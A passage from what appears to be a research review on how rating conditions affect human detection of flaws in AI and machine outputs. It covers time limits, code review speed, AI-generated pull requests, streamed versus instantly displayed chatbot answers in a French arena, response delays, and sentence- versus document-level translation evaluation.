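| Prompt and two 600-word answers | 1,250 | 5 min 13 s |

Even a quick reader, at 300 words a minute, would need more than four minutes for the longest task, and dense or technical text slows everyone down. Some of Bard's raters reportedly had three minutes for a response, which at 240 words a minute is enough to read 720 words, just over half of the longest task. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* took 57 seconds on average, enough to read about 230 words at the same speed.

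A time limit too short for one full read could bias a comparison between two answers as well as make it less accurate. A rater who reads in order and runs out of time can't penalize flaws in the unread end of the second answer, but has had the chance to notice every flaw in the first. Showing each model's answer first in half of the comparisons keeps this from favoring either model, but the individual votes remain unreliable.

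Reading a claim also takes far less time than checking it. *U-Lens* (2026) tested a tool that helps people decide which parts of a long AI answer to verify. Participants took an average of 3.52 minutes per check without the tool and 2.65 minutes with it, measured from choosing how to verify something to saving their decision. Each participant could make five checks, and used an average of 1.75 of them on error-free statements without the tool, compared with 0.13 with it.

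If each check takes 3.5 minutes, verifying ten claims takes 35 minutes, while reading the 600-word answer that contains them takes 2.5 minutes. A rater with three minutes for a 300-word answer has about 1.75 minutes left after reading it once, half the time a single check took in that study. With so little time, a rater can catch false claims mainly by already knowing they are false. Time limits have less effect on catching contradictions and broken instructions, because everything needed to notice them is on the screen.

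### Six minutes a case

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows how long careful checking takes. Its benchmark has 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three kinds of task: writing a math problem that meets several requirements, checking a claim against supplied evidence, and deciding whether a factual question has an answer. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labeled the responses as flawed or sound and explained the errors. One person annotated each case and another verified it. The work took about 90 hours, or 6 minutes per case.

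The texts were short. A typical claim-checking case had 523 tokens of input and an 83-token response from GPT-4. That is about 450 words, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token, and takes just under two minutes to read. Averaged over all three tasks and both models, reading a case once would take about 80 seconds, less than a quarter of the 6 minutes. The rest of the time went into rereading, comparing, looking things up and writing explanations. If the 90 hours include the second person's checking, each of the two people spent less than 6 minutes per case.

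In a separate test on 210 of the cases, experts reached an average F1 score of 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines the hit rate with precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are flawed. The average is high largely because experts caught between 97% and 100% of the flawed responses from Llama 2, the weaker model. With GPT-4, they missed 18% of the flawed math problems, 14% of the flawed responses about answerable questions and 5% of the flawed claim checks. Hardly any of their flags were wrong for either model.

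Both models are old, and the researchers designed the tasks to have clear right and wrong answers and require no specialist knowledge. More than 60% of the responses were flawed, so the experts had good reason to keep looking. Trained people working at their own pace would probably miss more if the flaws were rarer and the answers were longer and came from current models. Kamoi and colleagues did not test the same experts with a shorter limit, so their results can't show how many of these flaws the experts would catch in three minutes.

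According to FES, commercial raters' deadlines come from an average handling time for each type of task. An average is a poor basis for a limit when a few items need much more checking than the rest. Suppose nine answers need 2 minutes each and a tenth, full of unfamiliar claims, needs 12. The average is 3 minutes, and a 3-minute limit on every answer gives the first nine more time than they need and the tenth only a quarter of what it needs. If difficult answers also contain more flaws, raters have the least time, relative to what they need, for the answers with the most flaws. A rater who only had to meet the average over the whole batch could still spend 12 minutes on the tenth answer.

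### Deadlines with AI advice on the screen

Experiments on people who receive AI advice come closer to testing time limits directly. The advice is an AI output that may be flawed, and accepting bad advice amounts to missing a flaw. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people played doctors who prescribed medicine to sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason with each recommendation.

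In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without two timers on the screen. One timer counted down the whole session. The other counted down 60 seconds for each patient, then turned red and ran into negative numbers. Participants could keep working after the 60 seconds ran out. Choosing the best medicine scored 1, and choosing the second-best scored 0.5.

| Condition | Seconds per patient, without → with timers | Average score | Agreement with faulty advice |
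|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came first, timers raised the share of faulty recommendations that people accepted from 41% to 59%. The average score barely changed, partly because faulty advice came up in only 40% of puzzles, so the additional acceptances affected about 7 puzzles in 100. Second-best medicines also still earned half a point, and people who quickly accepted good advice lost no points by hurrying. A developer who tracked only average scores would have seen much faster work with almost the same scores, and overlooked the rise in accepted faulty advice.

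The timers did this without forcing anyone to stop, and their effect seems to last. In the first experiment, the same 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working with timers once, they kept the faster pace in later blocks without them. The researchers found no significant rise in accepted faulty advice in that experiment, so they switched to separate groups. A company that removes a timer to see whether its raters improve could run into the same problem.

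*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* found a similar effect. People under time pressure relied more on the AI's advice, including when it was wrong, though the effect on accuracy was slight.

Other results depend on when the time pressure is applied. Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer before they saw the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while less time to reconsider usually reduced it. One explanation is that people in a hurry keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if its advice came first and otherwise their own. This explanation is incomplete, because timers slightly increased agreement with faulty advice in Swaroop and colleagues'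 study even when people answered first. But the increase was less than half as large as when the advice came first, which is a reason to ask hurried raters for their own judgment before showing them the AI's.

Experts, too, relied more on an AI's estimates when a timer was running, in an experiment described in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A timer ran for half of the patches each time.

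*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the same experiment to count how often inaccurate advice overturned a correct estimate. This happened about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more common, but it left the final estimates further from the truth when it did happen. Counting these cases alone would therefore have shown no effect of the timer. Overall, the AI improved the experts' estimates and reduced the harm that time pressure did to their unaided work, so removing the advice would have made the hurried estimates worse.

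A longer time limit does not always lead to more scrutiny. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision based on documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began without it when the limit was 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly helped people who began without the chatbot but barely helped those who had it from the start.

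The researchers scored essays and did not count flaws in AI text, so the result is only indirect evidence about rating. It suggests that people who start with a fluent AI-written account may not use extra time to check the sources. Participants also rated their own critical thinking about the same in every condition. Raters' opinions about whether they had enough time, like those in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, may therefore be weak evidence about the flaws they missed.

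### Lines of code an hour

Software engineers were studying review speed before people began rating chatbots. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analyzed two sets of programs (371 and 246) from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work. They found that faster reviews removed a smaller share of defects, even after they accounted for developers' ability and other factors. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two-thirds of design defects and more than half of code defects.

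At 200 lines an hour, reviewers have 18 seconds per line, far longer than it takes to read one, but they could still miss almost half of the code defects. An article on CMCrossroads, a software engineering site, sets looser limits based on a large industrial study. It recommends staying below 500 lines an hour, or about 7 seconds per line, and reviewing 200 lines at a time, with a maximum of 400.

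Nobody assigned the speeds in these studies, and in code review the speed can be a result of the defects found as well as a cause. Suppose two people each read 400 lines at 500 lines an hour, which takes 48 minutes. One finds nothing. The other finds ten defects and spends 6 minutes writing up each, so that review takes 108 minutes and its recorded rate is 222 lines an hour. Both people read at the same speed, so slower reading didn't cause the extra finds. Adjusting for ability, as Kemerer and Paulk did, doesn't remove this problem.

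The industrial study has another weakness: it measures success by defects found per line. A quick review of clean code and a careless review of bad code both give a low number. Kemerer and Paulk's measure is better because it compares the defects a review removed with those that were present.

It is less clear which code defects reviewers miss when they are hurried. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that time pressure can seriously impede defect detection. It contrasts obvious errors within the changed lines, which reviewers may easily spot, with subtle logical errors and edge cases, which require a deep understanding of the whole codebase. This resembles the contrast between odd hands and slack guitar strings, but no experiment that assigned review times has confirmed it for code. The paper also cites a study at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed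 to possible defects, so the number of comments is a weak measure of how many flaws reviewers catch.

Coding agents have since greatly increased the amount of code that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company told its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the added ones were larger. People increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated reviewers soon covered more of the changes than people did.

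The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. For people who run fleets of coding agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines declined as well.

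Reviewers may spend more effort on AI-written code when they review it at all. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. The first finding covers only reviewed code, so the average number of rounds can rise even as the share of code that gets reviewed falls.

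None of these studies measured how long reviewers spent on each change, and only He and colleagues report what happened to the code afterward. The shares of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix stayed flat, even though human review had become more cursory. Automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or human comments may seldom have concerned serious defects, as the Microsoft figure suggests. Or the missed flaws may not have surfaced yet. The share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so a security hole or a failure on rare inputs had only a few months to cause trouble.

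## Text that streams in and text that appears at once

Code reviewers and most people who rate written answers can scroll back freely. This helps them catch flaws, because roughly 10% to 15% of a reader's eye movements go back to earlier words. Some presentation formats make rereading impossible, while others allow it but control how quickly new text arrives.

### When readers cannot look back

Schotter, Tran and Rayner (2014), in *Don’t Believe What You Read (Only Once)*, tested how well people understand sentences when they can see each word only once. Students read some sentences normally and others with a mask that covered each word as soon as their eyes had moved past it. They still set their own pace, but they understood the masked sentences less well. According to UC San Diego's news report on the experiment, *Don’t Believe What You Read (Only Once)*, the loss was similar for straightforward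 and ambiguous sentences.

That experiment measured comprehension. *The Importance of Reading Naturally* (Metzner, von der Malsburg and colleagues, 2016) came closer to a rating task by asking 72 students in Potsdam to judge whether short German texts were well formed. Some texts contained a noun whose grammatical gender did not match that of its article. Others contained an adjective that made no sense with its noun, as in "the inquisitive farm". A randomly chosen third of the students saw the words one at a time in the same spot, each for 0.3 seconds with a 0.3-second blank after it. The other students saw whole sentences and moved their eyes freely.

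The word-by-word group had enough time, since 0.6 seconds per word is 100 words a minute, less than half of normal reading speed. Yet the free readers judged the sentences more accurately, with about 2.8 times the odds of a correct answer in the researchers' statistical model. That would raise someone from 80% correct to about 92%. The gain was about as large for sound sentences as for flawed ones, although the estimates are imprecise. Free reading therefore seems to have helped people tell sound sentences from flawed ones, instead of just making them readier to object.

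When a sentence contained an error, free readers did better only if their eyes jumped back after reaching it. A brain response that typically follows a grammatical error also appeared only on trials where the eyes went back. Metzner and colleagues suggest that a reader who meets an odd word either looks for another interpretation or settles for one that is "good enough". A rater who settles would read the flawed sentence and carry on.

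Backward eye movements are only correlated with detecting errors, and people may look back because they have already noticed that something is wrong. The masking experiment is better evidence that rereading itself helps, because the experimenters controlled when readers could reread.

Readers don't always look back when they can, and the task affects how often they do. The title of Weiss and Kretzschmar (2018), *Comprehension demands modulate re-reading, but not first-pass reading behavior*, indicates that the level of understanding a task requires changes how much people reread but not how they first read the text. If more demanding questions lead to more rereading, a rater who only has to pick a favorite may look back less than one who has to answer detailed questions about the text.

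### Answers that raters hear

A rater listening to a spoken answer can't skim it or slow it down, and has to replay the recording to go back. Metzner and colleagues note that listening and word-by-word display constrain people in similar ways. This is a reason to expect raters to miss more flaws when listening, particularly contradictions between distant passages, because they have to remember the first passage when they hear the second. But the comparison is imperfect, because people have years of practice at listening, and a speaker's stress and pauses, which word-by-word display lacks, help show how the words fit together.

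Listeners also judge speakers by how fast they talk. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, summarize research in which people who spoke at a moderate or slightly fast rate seemed more competent, while those who spoke too fast seemed anxious and impatient. If this carries over to synthetic voices, raters might judge the same answer more accurate at one speaking rate than at another. But the research concerns impressions of human speakers, and a rater who finds a voice competent may still notice a wrong date.

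It is unclear how many flaws raters miss when listening that they would catch when reading. A developer could test this by giving the same flawed answers to three groups, one as audio, one as text, and one as audio with a transcript. If the transcript group caught flaws at the same rate as the text group, the audio group probably missed some because they couldn't look back. If the transcript group caught them at a lower rate, the voice itself would be a more likely cause.

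### How fast chatbots write

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying text piece by piece as the model writes it and keeping earlier text visible. Streaming limits how far ahead a person can read but lets them reread as much as they like, so the losses from masked or flashed words don't directly apply.

How much streaming slows a reader depends on the streaming speed. The table assumes a 300-word answer and a person who reads 240 words a minute. It uses the three speeds that Zhou and colleagues tested with text in its normal order.

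| Streaming speed (words a minute) | Time for the whole answer to appear | Words still unread when it has all appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1 min 53 s | Almost none |
| 600 | 30 s | 180 |
| 6,000 | 3 s | 288 |

At 160 words a minute, readers repeatedly catch up with the stream and have to wait. During the pauses, they may look back at earlier text or their attention may drift. At the two higher speeds, they do most of their reading after the text has finished streaming.

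Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, use the difference between streaming and reading speeds to save computing power. They propose slowing the stream during difficult passages, when people read more slowly anyway. In their model, reading speeds follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The slowest stream that keeps up with a share α of readers is then:

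s = exp(μ + z(α) × σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of reading speed, and z is the same function as in the formula for d′. If the median reader reads 240 words a minute and σ is 0.25 (an illustrative value), a stream of about 430 words a minute is fast enough for 99% of readers.

The researchers estimate that their method can cut computation by up to 16.8%, and they tested it on 300 people to see whether it harmed the user experience. They assume that streaming text faster than people read does no harm. That may be true of readers' comfort, but comfort doesn't show how many flaws they catch, and very fast delivery can change how people judge an answer.

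### A lottery in a French chatbot arena

The strongest evidence comparing streamed text with text that appears at once comes from compar:IA, a public website run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models, see the answers side by side, and can vote for one or call them equal. They can also add tags such as "complete", "superficial" or "incorrect".

In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor entered an opening prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly showed either a fresh answer, streamed as the model wrote it, or a replay of a stored one. To make replays look like streaming, the developers had the software release the stored text in pieces with short pauses. But the server cut a pause short whenever the other model produced text, so the median replay took 0.3 seconds to arrive, compared with 4.3 seconds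 for a fresh answer.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used this accident to study how delivery affects votes. They identified 11,699 answers that the site could have either generated or replayed, and 65% of them were replays. Among answers from the same model to the same prompt, whether an answer was replayed was unrelated to who was asking, and replays were only about 1% longer than fresh answers. Differences in votes between replays and fresh answers should therefore reflect delivery.

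Replays of stored answers won 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replay and a fresh answer. With the prompt held constant, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning such a vote by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 34). The loss was still 24.7 points after excluding prompts that depended on the date or current events, for which stored answers could be out of date.

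This is a large effect. In the standard model of a choice between two outputs, losing 78% of votes corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, so an answer that appeared at once lost about as many votes as one with a moderately noticeable flaw would. These figures exclude ties, which made up about a third of votes. When Chen and colleagues counted a tie as half a win, the loss fell to 15.9 points.

They also compared identical texts. Every replay copied an earlier answer, so many texts streamed in for one visitor and appeared at once for another. Of these, 265 received decisive votes in both forms. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed in and 29% when it appeared at once. This comparison rules out differences in wording as the explanation, although it is not randomized in the way the main comparison is.

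Raters also tagged the same text differently when it was replayed. Compared with the answer beside it, the text was 23.2 points less likely to be tagged complete, 12.2 points more likely to be tagged superficial and 7.0 points more likely to be tagged incorrect. The site's designers had expected faster answers, if anything, to seem more reliable.

Part of the penalty for a replay came from the contrast with an answer still being written beside it. Visitors could give each answer a thumbs-up, and 5.6% of answers got one when both were fresh. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay, so people judged replays more harshly even when no other answer was streaming. When both answers were replays, the one on the left won 49% of decisive votes. A rating tool that loads two stored answers at once should therefore favor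 neither model, though raters may like both answers less than if they had watched them stream.

Making a streamed answer slower did not win it more votes. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of waiting from delays caused by heavy traffic, which were unrelated to the prompt. Their sample contained 324,029 conversations, with 80,205 decisive votes. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 points, a range that includes zero, but it made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a follow-up question. In a separate collection of 4.4 million replies, ChatGPT users were also less likely to continue after slow ones. A vote between two slow answers can't show this drop in follow-up questions.

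### Visible effort or easier reading

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why a streamed answer might win. The first is that people value work they can see, which Buell and Norton called the labor illusion in 2011. In their experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, users valued the service more when they could watch the search than when they got identical results at once. The number of sites actually searched made no difference. Longer waits added no value either, which fits the arena's results for slow streaming. A replay may lose because it looks as if the model put no work into it.

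The second is that streaming makes the text easier to read. Words that arrive at a manageable pace may hold a reader's attention, while readers may skim a block of text that arrives all at once or take it for a stock reply. An older experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe supports this idea. Tombaugh and colleagues displayed text at 15, 30, 120 or 960 characters a second. People understood it better at 30, or about 300 words a minute, than at 15 or 960. Comprehension at 120 did not clearly differ from comprehension at 30.

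The arena's own figures fit this second explanation less well. In the congestion study, a typical answer had about 1,750 characters, or roughly 290 words, and took around 20 seconds to finish. That is nearly 900 words a minute even counting the initial wait, so few visitors could have read along to the end. If streaming makes long answers easier to read, it probably helps mainly with the opening lines.

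The estimated loss was 19.1 points for answers under 300 characters and 48.1 for those over 1,500. An effect of reading along should instead be strongest for short answers, which are easier to follow as they appear. But the estimates for shorter answers are imprecise, and a separate test found no clear trend with length. A long block of text may also put readers off more than a short one, so the pattern doesn't rule out reading along as an explanation.

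If visitors infer effort from how an answer appears, they may notice the same flaws in both versions but be less forgiving when the answer appears at once. In the inspection model, this would mainly affect the decision. If visitors read the two versions differently because one is easier to read, delivery also changes which flaws they notice, which would affect the search.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether people prefer gradual text because they infer that the model put in more effort or because it is easier to read. Everyone would see the same answers over the same total time, but some people would see the text unfold at a readable pace and others would see most of it arrive in a final burst. Half of each group would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. Inferred effort would be the likelier cause if this information weakened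 the preference for gradual text without making it less comfortable to read, while easier reading would be the likelier cause if the preference persisted.

### Were the extra "incorrect" tags right?

None of this shows whether people catch more or fewer flaws when text streams, because Chen and colleagues did not check the answers for errors. The additional "incorrect" tags could be right or wrong. People may catch mistakes in a complete block of text that they overlook while watching text arrive, or they may dislike the replay for another reason and call it incorrect to justify their vote.

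The total number of tags can't settle this. Suppose a fifth of the stored texts contain an error, and replaying them raises the overall share tagged "incorrect" from 6% to 13%.

| | Sound texts tagged | Flawed texts tagged | All texts tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Replayed, if people catch more errors | 5% | 45% | 13% |
| Replayed, if people are only harsher | 11% | 21% | 13% |

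In the second row, d′ rises from about 0.4 to 1.5, so replaying the answers makes people much better at finding errors. In the third row, d′ stays at about 0.4 and only the criterion falls. A developer who saw only the overall shares could not tell the two cases apart.

Extra time to check replays is unlikely to explain much of the penalty against them. A replay is complete while the other answer is still being written, which could help visitors catch its errors. But when both answers streamed, the one that finished first also gave visitors a few extra seconds to check it, and it didn't tend to lose. Answers shown beside a slow one even got slightly more thumbs-up.

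General dislike seems more likely, because several tags were affected. The biggest change was in "complete", and voters also called replayed texts less useful. If voters had mainly been finding more false statements, "incorrect" should have stood out more. Still, someone who finds a serious error may mark an answer down on everything, so the tags alone can't show which explanation is right. Tombaugh and colleagues' results suggest a worse possibility, that people understand text less well when it appears almost instantly and also object to it more.

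Experts could test this by checking the stored texts for errors without knowing how each was delivered. Researchers would compare the "incorrect" tags on sound and flawed texts, and calculate d′ and the criterion separately for the streamed and replayed versions. They should count the tags on each text directly, because the published 7.0-point figure is relative to the neighboring answer and could partly reflect fewer complaints about that answer.

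There may be too little existing data for a clear answer. Visitors rarely used the "incorrect" tag, and separating the sound texts from the flawed ones would leave few tags in each group. Ten prompts account for 62% of the answers in the lottery, and many of the prompts were simple questions that current models seldom get wrong, such as what the capital of France is.

A new experiment with planted errors would avoid these problems. It could randomly assign the display and, as Chen and colleagues suggest, ask people how likely a specific claim is to be correct before they give an overall judgment. Asking about the claim first would help separate what people believe from the reasons they give for a vote. But it would also point them to the flaw, so a second group should look for errors without prompting.

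### Display speed and delay in the laboratory

Laboratory studies have controlled delivery more precisely, but most measured people's impressions. Zhou and colleagues asked 297 people to imagine writing with an AI tool and showed them prepared passages at the three speeds in the table above. In other versions, the characters appeared backward or in random order. Participants rated each passage after all of it had appeared.

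People gave the highest quality ratings to text that appeared at 600 words a minute, which was also the speed they found most comfortable to read. The researchers had predicted that display would not affect perceived quality, because they had randomly matched passages to displays. Differences in display accounted for about 19% of the variation in comfort but only about 2% in quality. Text in backward or random order seemed less trustworthy than text in normal order.

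Some participants' comments linked display speed to the quality of the content. One wrote that slow text gives "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which led them to assume that the response was accurate. Another said that the faster versions lacked depth, although speed was unrelated to what the passages contained. The study did not measure whether participants noticed errors. Its effect on quality ratings was small compared with the large loss of votes in the French arena, perhaps because laboratory participants rated one passage at a time, while arena visitors usually saw the replay beside an answer that was still appearing.

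According to Chen and colleagues, a third study (Jin and Gong, 2026) found that people accepted AI responses more readily when the text appeared word by word than when it appeared line by line, because they felt more immersed. The effect was weaker when people needed to understand the content, as raters do. Acceptance doesn't measure how many errors people catch, but a greater willingness to accept answers would be harmful if it extended to false claims.

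A delay before the first word also changes how people judge an answer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 240 people used a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting to write, then always streamed at the same speed. On a seven-point scale, people rated its answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The delay did not significantly affect trust ratings, the number of prompts people sent or how often they copied the answers.

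Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. A few said that longer waits led them to work differently, for instance by double-checking the output. The researchers did not test whether participants caught more errors as a result. The higher rating for thoughtfulness does not contradict the arena's finding that slow answers gained no votes, because Tan and colleagues delayed only the start of the answer, while heavy traffic in the arena lengthened the whole process.

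People can take slowness as a good or a bad sign, so the same delay could make one AI output seem careful and another seem faulty. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged an algorithm's predictions less accurate when it produced them slowly, apparently because they thought prediction should be easy for a machine. Tan and colleagues cite a study of image generators in which some users took longer waits to mean that the AI was "thinking harder", and sometimes rated identical pictures more highly.

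*Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring missed flaws. In the study, 68 people checked factual claims with the help of an AI that gave reasons for its answers. The reasons were sometimes correct and sometimes incorrect, and they appeared immediately, after a delay or only on request. Correct reasons increased people's trust, confidence and use of the AI's advice. When and how the reasons appeared had no significant effect on any of these.

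Because the researchers knew which reasons were wrong, people's use of the advice is some evidence of how well they caught errors, unlike the other studies' ratings. But opposite changes could have occurred despite the lack of an overall effect. If a delayed explanation led people to reject more bad advice and also more good advice, their total use of advice might fall only slightly. The study also divided 68 participants among several conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

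Tan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which well-designed pauses helped people distinguish correct from incorrect AI advice and made them less likely to rely on it too much. Those pauses gave people a reason or an opportunity to think before accepting an answer. Slow streaming doesn't necessarily do that, because a rater may spend the extra seconds just waiting for the next word.

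## Judging sentences, whole documents or short clips

Many rating tasks show only one sentence, one claim or two seconds of video at a time, never the whole output. This lets raters concentrate on a small part but removes its context. Showing a whole document keeps the context, but raters must then spread the same attention over much more text.

The unit that raters see can also be larger than the unit they judge. The three common arrangements tend to hide different flaws.

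| What raters see | What they judge | Flaws likely to go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | That sentence | Contradictions, names that change, wrong pronouns, omissions |
| Whole document | Each sentence in turn | Flaws that belong to no single sentence |
| Whole document | The document as a whole | Small local errors, and any error after the first if one is enough for a bad verdict |

### A claim of human parity in translation

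Much of the evidence comes from machine translation. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether the missing context explained this result. They hired professional translators with at least three years' experience to rate the same human and machine translations. Raters saw both translations of either a single sentence or a whole article, which averaged about eight sentences, and chose the better one or called a tie. One group also saw the Chinese and judged adequacy, meaning how well each translation expressed the original. Another group saw only the English and judged fluency. To catch careless raters, the researchers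 scrambled the words of one translation in some pairs.

| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy, articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

On adequacy, raters had no significant preference between single sentences but significantly preferred the human translation of whole articles. That alone doesn't prove that context mattered, because the two results could fall just on either side of the significance threshold. But excluding ties, the human translation won 45.5% of the votes on sentences and 58.4% of those on articles, a gap that would arise by chance only about once in 80 tries if every vote were independent. The votes were not fully independent, though. All 208 adequacy votes on sentences came from two people, because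 the researchers had to discard some raters' sentence votes where the sentences overlapped with articles they had read.

On fluency, raters preferred the human translation in both formats. Seeing whole articles mostly turned votes for the machine into ties.

One of the articles reports on a festival in Hong Kong's Victoria Park. The machine translation gave its name as the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. The human translator wrote "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" both times. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* that a fluency rater who sees only the second sentence has little reason to object, since a festival could be named after pythons. The rater can notice the inconsistency when both sentences are shown.

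The second sentence also has a flaw that the first doesn't help raters spot. The machine gave the dates as "12 to 14 July", but the Chinese sentence doesn't mention a month. In either format, a rater given only these two sentences can catch this by reading the Chinese but not from the English alone.

Errors that show up only in context were fairly rare. One of the researchers classified the errors in 150 sentences and found a context error that fit no other category in 12 machine-translated sentences and 6 human-translated ones. Wrong words appeared in 85 machine-translated sentences and 51 human-translated ones. Context-only errors may therefore explain only part of the shift in votes. Knowing what an article is about also makes it easier to notice a wrong word within a single sentence.

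The shift did not recur when Läubli and colleagues compared the machine with a second professional translation. On adequacy, the human version's share of votes rose from 46.6% for sentences to 50.0% for articles, but the machine's share rose more, from 34.6% to 41.0%, as ties became less common. Heavy editing had made the second translation fluent but less accurate, and 62 of its 150 sentences left out some of the meaning, compared with 22 in the first translation. Whether judging a larger unit favors the human translator therefore depends on the flaws in each version.

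The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs large human evaluations every year, began showing raters document context in 2019. An English-to-Czech system that had outscored the human translation the year before scored significantly below it that year. The gap in standardized scores was 11% to 22% when raters scored segments (usually sentences) without context, 24% when they scored segments with context, and 39% when they scored whole documents.

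### Two interfaces for the same job

In 2019, WMT's raters saw one segment at a time, in order, and could not go back. After the last segment, they saw the whole document and scored that too. In 2020, the whole document appeared on one scrollable page, and raters could change earlier scores until they submitted the document. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly 400,000 segment scores from the two years.

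A task of 200 segments took 1 hour 51 minutes in 2020, up 68% from 1 hour 6 minutes. The time to score a single segment rose 47%, from about 16 seconds to 24. Raters spent 66% longer on the first three segments of a document but only 20% longer on the last three, which suggests they read ahead before scoring.

Raters changed only 1.9% of their segment scores. Perhaps they had already learned what they needed by reading ahead. Or they may have noticed problems late in the document and not bothered to go back. In that case, a contradiction between the second and ninth sentences would lower only the ninth sentence's score, or neither score.

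Agreement between raters on document scores rose from 0.28 in the first year to 0.33 in the second (1 is perfect agreement) when scores within 15 points of each other counted as the same. Agreement on averaged segment scores fell from 0.43 to 0.39. Agreement on document scores also fell when measured with a statistic that accounts for the size of each disagreement. The texts and translation systems also differed between the years, so the interface may not have caused any of these changes. Higher agreement also doesn't show that raters caught more flaws, because two raters who miss the same error still agree.

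A smaller experiment kept the texts constant and deliberately inserted errors. In *The Impact of Text Presentation on Translator Performance*, Läubli, Simianer and colleagues (2020) had 20 professional translators check German translations of English news articles. Each article appeared either as continuous text or with every sentence in its own box. Participants could scroll through the whole article for context in both formats.

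In one task, participants looked for repeated words, missing words and nonsensical sentences, which they could find by comparing each sentence with its original. Correct judgments took roughly 120 seconds with boxes and 150 with continuous text, and accuracy was about the same. In another task, each article contained one error that participants could detect only by reading more than one sentence. They corrected 57% to 58% of wrong pronouns in continuous text and 38% to 48% in boxes, depending on whether the original was beside or above the translation. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The format made no difference for names translated inconsistently.

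In the continuous format, the original and the translation scrolled separately, and one participant called a version of this format "a scrolling and matching nightmare". A better design might have given the continuous format a larger advantage on pronouns.

### Noticed but not recorded

Raters who see a whole document can notice that it is inconsistent and still not reflect this in their ratings. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues showed this in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), where ten professional translators gave 18,420 ratings to English-to-Korean translations. They used Error Span Annotation (ESA), highlighting faulty words and scoring each segment from 0 to 100.

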